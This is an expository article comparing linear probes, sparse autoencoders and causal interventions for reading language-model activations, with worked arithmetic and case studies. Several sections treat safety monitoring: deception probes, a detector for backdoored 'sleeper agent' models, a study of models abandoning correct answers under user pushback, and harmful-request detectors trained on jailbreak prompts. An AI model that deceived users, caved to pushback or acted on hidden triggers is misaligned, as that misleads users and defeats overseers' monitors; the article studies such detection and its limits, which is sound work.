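# When linear probes, sparse dictionaries and causal interventions disagree about what a model represents

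## Three ways of reading a model's activations

Interpretability research studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of it examines activations, the numbers a language model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. One reason is safety. A model's answers may not show that it is deceiving a user, assisting a crime or treating a conversation as a test, and researchers hope to detect this in the activations. They can train a small classifier on the activations, break them down into a learned list of recurring patterns, or change them and watch the output. The results often conflict, even for a single concept in a single model, partly because the methods test different claims, all of which are commonly phrased as "the model represents X".

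### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither overwrites the vector; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

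hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and h′ₗ is the vector halfway through that layer, once the attention module has added its part. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation.

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much. No operation in the network singles out the axes of the residual stream, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space. The idea that concepts lie along directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks in general represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the claim in 2022. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in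 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature linearly, is false because some transformers represent the days of the week on a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that models represent some features linearly, because a defender can always reply that the claim didn't include the feature that failed. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is testable only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can make a large difference. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones in the activations with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours",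 accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

Superposition is the related hypothesis that models store many more features than an activation has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular. They can only come close, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others.

### Linear probes

To build a linear probe for a concept, say deception, a researcher collects texts with and without it, runs the model on them and saves the activation h of each text at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a number b so that

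p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

comes out near 1 for the deceptive texts and near 0 for the rest. The dot product w·h measures how far the activation extends along w, b shifts the cut-off, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones. A cheaper recipe skips the fitting and sets w to the difference of means: the average activation of the deceptive texts minus the average activation of the honest ones.

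For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding b gives 1, so the probe outputs sigmoid(1), or about 0.73.

The labels determine what a probe learns. If the deceptive texts in the training set are also longer or ruder, the fitted direction may track length or rudeness.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations over a large body of text, so that it rewrites each activation as

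h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vectors dᵢ make up the dictionary and stay the same for every input. The strengths fᵢ vary from one activation to the next, and nearly all of them are zero. A feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given token. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, which is how the method allows for superposition. An encoder computes all the strengths in one step, and training minimises

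‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Counting the nonzero strengths would be a more natural penalty, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. Designers also fix the length of every dᵢ at one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. The penalty still reduces the strengths of features that are clearly present. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

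Suppose a dictionary holds d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and d₃ = (−1, 0). The activation (2, 1) from the example above is then 2d₁ + 1d₂, with a coefficient of zero on d₃. This sum doesn't show what d₁ represents, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the texts on which a feature is strongest and propose a name. To test the dictionary as a detector, they can train a k-sparse probe, a classifier that uses only k of the features.

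### Interventions

Probes and SAEs analyze activations without changing the model's computation. An intervention alters an activation partway through the forward pass, and the remaining layers then run on the altered vector.

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. For an activation h and a direction u of length one, the new activation is h − (u·h)u. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = u and α = 3, the same activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4). Activation patching replaces the activation, or only its component along some direction, with the one from a run on another input. Barez and colleagues measure the effect of patching as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a number computed from the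 model's output, such as the difference between its scores for two answers.

In the worked example, ablation lowers the probe's output from 0.73 to 0.27 and steering raises it to 0.98. The interventions use the same direction as the probe, so arithmetic guarantees these changes, and any evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. If the model gives deceptive answers less often after ablation and more often after steering, later layers probably depend on something along that direction. If its behaviour doesn't change, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

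### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector produces a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as an alarm. Suppose a probe gives four deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four deceptive answers, a detection rate of 75 per cent, and flags one of the five honest ones, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. Other thresholds trade one kind of error for the other:

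| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector usually scores honest answers above deceptive ones.

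AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If an unfamiliar style of text raised all nine scores by the same amount, the AUROC would stay at 0.85, but a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the threshold of 0.5 produces 75 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones per 100,000 answers. The detection rate at a very low false positive rate is usually more informative for anyone running a monitor.

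### What "the model represents deception" can mean

The sentence may mean that deception can be decoded from the activations, that it is one of the units in which the model itself encodes information, or that the model causally uses it.

Probes test whether a feature can be decoded from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a layer, over a given distribution of inputs, if some W and b let Wh + b predict it with an average error within a stated tolerance. The definition does not involve later layers. A failed probe shows less than a successful one, because the property may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers often take poor performance to mean that the property is absent, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses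 of probing.

Interventions test whether a model uses a feature to produce its output. Lee and colleagues count a decodable feature as used if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. Decodability and causal use do not always coincide. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports relations between concepts that are decodable in all four models tested but differ widely in causal influence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports cases in image models where activations affect the answer although probes recover little from them.

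The claim about units is the hardest to test, and dictionaries provide evidence about it. A probe's direction reflects labels that a researcher chose. An SAE learns its directions from the statistics of the activations alone, so a feature that lines up with deception is some evidence that the model's own representation distinguishes deception. The strength of that evidence depends on whether dictionaries find the right units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives conditions under which even a dictionary that is too small recovers true atoms. Terminology adds to the difficulty, because Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour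 related to it, and a newly trained dictionary entry has not yet been shown to do either.

Philosophers of cognitive science ask for more than any one of these methods provides. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts three of their criteria to language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first, because its cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property. To establish the second, Harding requires an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and worsens the model's output.

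Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. To test for this, one shifts the activation until probes give the correct label, then checks whether the output improves. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) cites an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on sentences where a language model had failed to match the verb to its subject. They adjusted the model's activations so that a probe's prediction moved towards the correct grammatical number (singular or plural), and the model's accuracy rose.

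The requirement that a representation can be wrong responds to a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) restates. If a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off, what makes that state a mistaken "dog" rather than a correct "dog, or horse in poor light"? The same question arises when a deception probe responds to the villain in a short story. The probe may have made an error about deception, or its direction may have stood for something wider all along, such as any talk of deceiving. In the second case, a new threshold will not help, and the training labels need to change.

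*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that criterion and objects that Harding's criteria tie each representation to one task, which makes the resulting claims less general. For safety work, that restriction seems more like a useful warning, because a direction that a model uses to answer true-or-false questions may play no part when the model misleads a customer. Harding's criteria also don't settle what the units of representation are, since they allow one pattern of activations to represent several properties at once.

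### What a safety monitor needs

An alarm that sends transcripts to a human reviewer only requires that the relevant information can be decoded from the model's activations, including on the text it processes in deployment. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The difference between mean activations, computed from prompts that could be unrelated to the bad behaviour, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, and the alarm did not require showing that the models used that direction.

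An operator who wants to prevent deception by removing a direction needs one that the model causally uses, because ablating an unused direction leaves the behaviour unchanged. An auditor who wants to certify that a model has no hidden aims needs a nearly complete list of units, which neither a probe that detects nothing nor a dictionary without an entry for deception provides. An operator who confuses these requirements may discard a good deception monitor because ablating its direction has no effect, or install a bad one because steering along its direction changes the model's behaviour.

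## Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Ablating the direction of an accurate probe may leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The probe may read something that only correlates with the concept. It may also read the concept itself, but later layers do not use that information or other components supply it again after the ablation. Behaviour may also stay the same because the direction that best separates two classes is usually not the direction in which activations move when the class changes.

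### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so part of its accuracy may come from what it has learned rather than from what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

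| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

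A selective probe can still read a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may be identifying the word. They propose instead predicting the activation from a list of labelled properties, then dropping one property at a time. If dropping grammatical category while keeping word identity does not worsen the prediction, the category adds nothing beyond what the remaining properties provide.

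*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, and the best model for such a task only memorises. More recent work designs the control to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a deception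 probe would shuffle the labels among answers of similar length and topic.

### Amnesic probing

Control tasks can't show whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran BERT's word-prediction layer on the remaining activations. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

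| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues' probes found phrase boundaries in BERT far more accurately than guessing, which would score about 59 per cent, yet removing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. Removing grammatical dependencies caused the largest drop, to 7 per cent accuracy. This result is the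 least informative because the removal deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions also lowered accuracy to 12 per cent.

The result for phrase boundaries holds only for one layer and one kind of input. For the results in the table, Elazar and colleagues removed the information at BERT's last layer and left the word to be predicted visible in the input. When they hid the word, removing phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random removal did. The drop was largest when they removed the information in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still encode them in its last layer without using them there.

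They also tested whether later layers could recover part of speech after it was removed from one layer, by training new probes on those later layers. When the word was visible, later probes lost only 6 to 13 points if the removal came in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points if it came higher up. One explanation is that the procedure deletes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers can rebuild the property from whatever remains, including the identity of the word. This fits the results with the word hidden, where later probes never got above 42 per cent after a removal at the second layer. Successfully deleting information at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network runs without it.

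### Why the best reading direction is not the best steering direction

Suppose the activations of two classes follow normal distributions with means m₀ and m₁ and the same covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The best possible detector ranks an activation h by how much more probable it is under class 1 than under class 0:

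log p₁(h)/p₀(h) = −½(h − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m₁) + ½(h − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m₀)

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, which leaves (m₁ − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹h plus a constant. The optimal probe is therefore

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes, no other score has a higher AUROC under these assumptions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariances. For any direction w, the AUROC is

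Φ( w·(m₁ − m₀) / √(2wᵀSw) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the first coordinate contains the class signal plus a large disturbance, the second contains only the same disturbance, and each has a little noise of its own. This can give m₁ − m₀ = (1, 0) and S = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]], so w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) is about (5.2, −4.8). The probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the disturbance and gives an AUROC of about 0.95. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate and reaches 0.75. A detector that used only the second coordinate would do no better than guessing.

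Suppose a researcher wants to turn the average member of class 0, at (0, 0), into a member of class 1. Adding the difference of means moves it to (1, 0), the centre of class 1. Moving it along w instead, until the first coordinate reaches 1, takes it to (1, −0.91). That point is unusual because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together in this model. It lies about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of class 1, measured relative to S.

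The effect on behaviour depends on the later layers. If they respond to an activation through a weight vector r, adding v changes their response by r·v. Adding m₁ − m₀ always changes the response by its average difference between the classes, whatever r is, but adding w can change it by a different amount or in the opposite direction. With r = (1, 2), the difference of means raises the response by 1, while w lowers it by about 4.3, so using w to steer towards the class would move the output away from it. With r = (1, −1), the later layers cancel the disturbance just as the probe does, and w is more effective than the difference of means for an edit of the same length. Labelled activations are therefore enough to find the best reading direction but not the best steering direction, which depends on r.

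*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) follows Haufe and colleagues in calling the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern; in the example, Sw = (1, 0). *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this kind of correction to brain recordings, because a decoder can cancel correlated noise by putting weight on sources that have no relevant signal.

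Intermediate directions are possible too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses a family that runs from the probe to the difference of means. A standard way to build one is to add a multiple λ of the identity matrix to S before inverting it. In the example this gives:

| λ | Direction, scaled to start with 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.91) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.48) | 0.87 |
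| 10 | (1, −0.09) | 0.77 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect on a logistic probe. Two teams that train otherwise identical probes with different penalties may therefore report different steering results.

### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction on true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models. They first used patching to show that activations at the end of a statement affect whether a model labels it true or false. They then trained probes on one subject, such as the locations of cities, and used the resulting directions to edit activations for statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scored the edits so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

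| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

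The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal the gap in the 13B model. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. Unless the two directions coincide, this makes the logistic edit shorter than the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, the logistic edit would be (0.55, −0.50), which moves the first coordinate only about half as far as the difference of means does. The difference of means worked better under this scaling, but the results don't separate the effect of direction from that of length.

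Marks and Tegmark also found a direction that steered well but classified badly. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. On some sets of true and false statements, these probes did worse than chance. Yet the difference of means from this text scored 0.70 and 0.54 at steering the 13B model, far above the 0.13 and 0.19 of the logistic truth probe trained on cities. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may explain why the direction steered well. If so, a direction for likely text can change true-or-false answers without representing truth.

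Using a truth direction can help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its prediction of the following tokens.

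### The gap by layer and by model

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* examines this gap in a 12-layer image transformer fine-tuned to count between 1 and 10 black shapes. The model turns each patch of a picture into a token and uses an extra CLS token to gather information about the whole picture. The researchers patched activations between a picture with two shapes and a copy with one shape missing, and trained linear probes to read the count from the same kinds of token.

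The two-shape picture and the one-shape picture have a shape in common. Patching that shape's middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers, probes read the count from shape tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed 90 per cent in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

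The researchers tentatively suggest that patching the CLS token in the middle layers has little effect because attention is still moving information from the shapes to that token, which resupplies what the patch replaced. By the final layers, they suggest, this transfer has ended and the network no longer reads the count in the shape tokens, so patching those tokens has little effect either. The opposite mismatch, where patching changes the answer but a probe cannot read the count, is easier to explain, because patching a whole token also moves information that a linear probe for the exact count would miss. For example, patching the rectangle's token from a picture of three shapes into a version with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The pattern held in 20 pairs of pictures, all tested on one small model with perfect accuracy on an artificial task.

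*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares four language models on relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". The method estimates a direction for each parent category from the way the model transforms the entity's activation into the parent's. Decoding succeeds if the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the entity's activation. For the causal test, the researchers subtract the direction for France from "Paris", add the direction for Germany, and check whether Germany becomes the more probable answer. Averaging the paper's results over its five domains (locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms) gives:

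| Model | Correct parent decoded | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% |

Qwen3 14B is slightly easier to decode than Llama 3.1 8B but much harder to steer. For organisms, its figures are 80 per cent for decoding and 12 per cent for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits along random directions succeeded 0.14 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the estimated directions on the same test, so a large push in any direction is not enough. Each edit applied to the entity's last token at every layer, so later layers could do little to restore the old parent there. But other tokens could still carry it, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen3 14B doesn't use the direction or has another source for the same information.

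Decoding also transferred better than steering. Replacing the separate maps for each domain with one shared map lowered decoding accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 66 per cent and steering success from 56 to 36 per cent. A monitor may therefore work on new subject matter where steering along the same direction fails.

### Giving in to the user

When a user doubts a correct answer, a language model sometimes switches to a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for an activation direction linked to this behaviour in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 568 trivia questions and followed correct answers with four kinds of pushback, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they calculated the difference between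 the mean activations for the two outcomes. They averaged these differences over questions to get the direction, then tested it on held-out questions against a minimum AUROC of 0.70 set in advance. In three models, they ablated the direction at every layer and counted how often correct answers still flipped.

| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
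| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the ablation lowered the flip rate from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the behaviour remained. Neither of the other ablations had a detectable effect, although the direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B had clearly outperformed a control with shuffled labels. All three directions are differences of means, so the covariance argument can't explain the null results.

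Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that probe quality predicts causal relevance is plausible, but three models of different sizes and from two families are little evidence for it. The interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its ablation may have worked as well as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Only the result for Llama 3.1 8B excludes an effect of that size. Qwen2.5 14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil did not run its ablation because of a spending limit they had set in advance.

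The directions may also partly track something correlated with giving in, such as the wording of the pushback. Each question received each kind of pushback once, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compares two kinds of pushback. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57 per cent of the attention heads in the first layer separated the outcomes better than their own shuffled controls. So little processing has happened by the first layer that these heads can't yet encode a decision to give in, and they probably respond to the wording.

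### Readable early in training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap during training at eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters). On four families of simple answer-format tasks, linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by training step 1,000 at every size. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the same information. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

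Xun then steered along the probe directions and compared the effect with that of equally long pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the two effects were indistinguishable. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, steering moved the output away from the intended answer. In the fifth, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, it moved the output toward that answer. Chance would produce about two exceptions in 48, so the single success is weak evidence of a real effect. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the four reversals, because they have the same sign and cluster in time. A probe direction that cancels noise could produce them, as in the example with r = (1, 2), but Xun did not test for this.

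Xun concludes that a probe can read a property very accurately long before editing the model along the probe's direction changes its output. The results on these tasks support the claim about reading well, but the claim about editing has two weaknesses. First, Xun used the directions of logistic probes, which are poor candidates for steering according to both the covariance argument and Marks and Tegmark's 13B results. Second, the measurements were coarse for large models. No edit along a probe direction changed the output score by more than 0.016, while typical random edits changed it by about 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. The near-perfect probe scores also call for caution, because if a barely trained model already yields an AUROC of 0.99, the label can probably be read from surface features of the prompt.

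Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found nearly the opposite order in two of the same Pythia models. They measured how strongly the error in next-token prediction responds to small changes along a probe's directions, relative to random directions and to a control task. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 linguistic concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and for 9 of 12 in the 1-billion-parameter one. The studies use different concepts and different measures of influence, so they don't directly contradict each other, but information does not always become readable before the model uses it.

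### What a null intervention proves

An intervention can have no effect for several reasons even when the model uses the concept. Suppose an activation holds two copies of a signal, with strengths a and b, and a later layer responds to the larger one. If both strengths are 1, ablating just one copy changes nothing, although the model depends on the pair. Steering would reveal the dependence, because raising a above b increases the response. If the later layer instead responds to the smaller copy, raising just one copy does nothing, but ablating one removes the response. Null results from both ablation and steering are therefore stronger evidence that the model does not use the concept than a null result from only one of them.

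If a probe estimates a direction poorly, ablating that direction may remove little of the signal the model uses. Let u be the direction the model uses, û the researcher's estimate of it, and θ the angle between them. Ablating û leaves a fraction sin²θ of the signal along u, which is half at 45 degrees and three quarters at 60 degrees. The direction for Qwen2.5 1.5B was estimated from only 61 questions in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, so it could easily be far from any direction the model uses. An estimated direction may also mix several features with different roles, which is why researchers have split a truth probe into dictionary features and tested those separately.

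Some of these explanations can be tested. New probes, trained on later layers after the ablation, show whether the information has come back, as they did in BERT. Random edits of equal length show how large an effect to expect from any disturbance. Because interventions can be faulty, an edit with a known effect is used to check whether the set-up can detect one. The confidence interval shows how large an effect the null result can rule out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lower end of the interval is a fall of 2.0 percentage points in a flip rate of 21.2 per cent. This is good evidence that ablating this one direction has no large effect, but the model may still represent capitulation in some other way.

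## Why dictionary features detect harmful intent worse than a plain probe

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe on the full activation, or dense probe, detected requests for harmful help in unfamiliar text better than a detector built from a few entries of a sparse dictionary. They were testing the opposite prediction, which assumes that dictionary entries match the concepts a model uses. In that case, the sparse detector could rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental differences between the training classes. A dense probe has thousands of weights and so more room to pick up those differences.

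### The DeepMind experiment

The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The training set combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help causing harm, whether or not the model would have refused. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals. To make the harmless class harder to recognise, the team also placed harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the request.

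This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, including harmless prompts that sound toxic. Its jailbreaks and innocent tasks did not appear in the training set.

The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single dictionary feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. k-sparse probes with five or more features came close to the dense probe, although according to the team's own summary, fitting the training set took about 20. These probes were nearly perfect in distribution, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's out of distribution.

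The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The team suspected that these SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on the model's own chat responses. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

In another test, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The table gives the resulting drop in AUROC.

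| Dictionary | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 from about 0.999 means that the probe ranks about 49 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of about one. The reconstruction keeps what separates harmful from harmless prompts in familiar text but loses part of what separates them in unfamiliar text. The probe's sparsity can't explain the drop, because this probe could use every feature in the dictionary.

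The dictionary did help before the final runs, by exposing a flaw in the data. Among the features that best separated the two classes, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences. Without that correction, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks, so the dictionary is part of the reason to trust its score of 0.999.

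### The gap on other tasks

The weakness of SAE probes may not be specific to harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They tested whether a researcher who already has five standard methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

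Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, although the researchers had expected dictionaries to help more in these conditions. They cut training sets to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed in language or style from the training data, SAE probes generally did worse than logistic regression.

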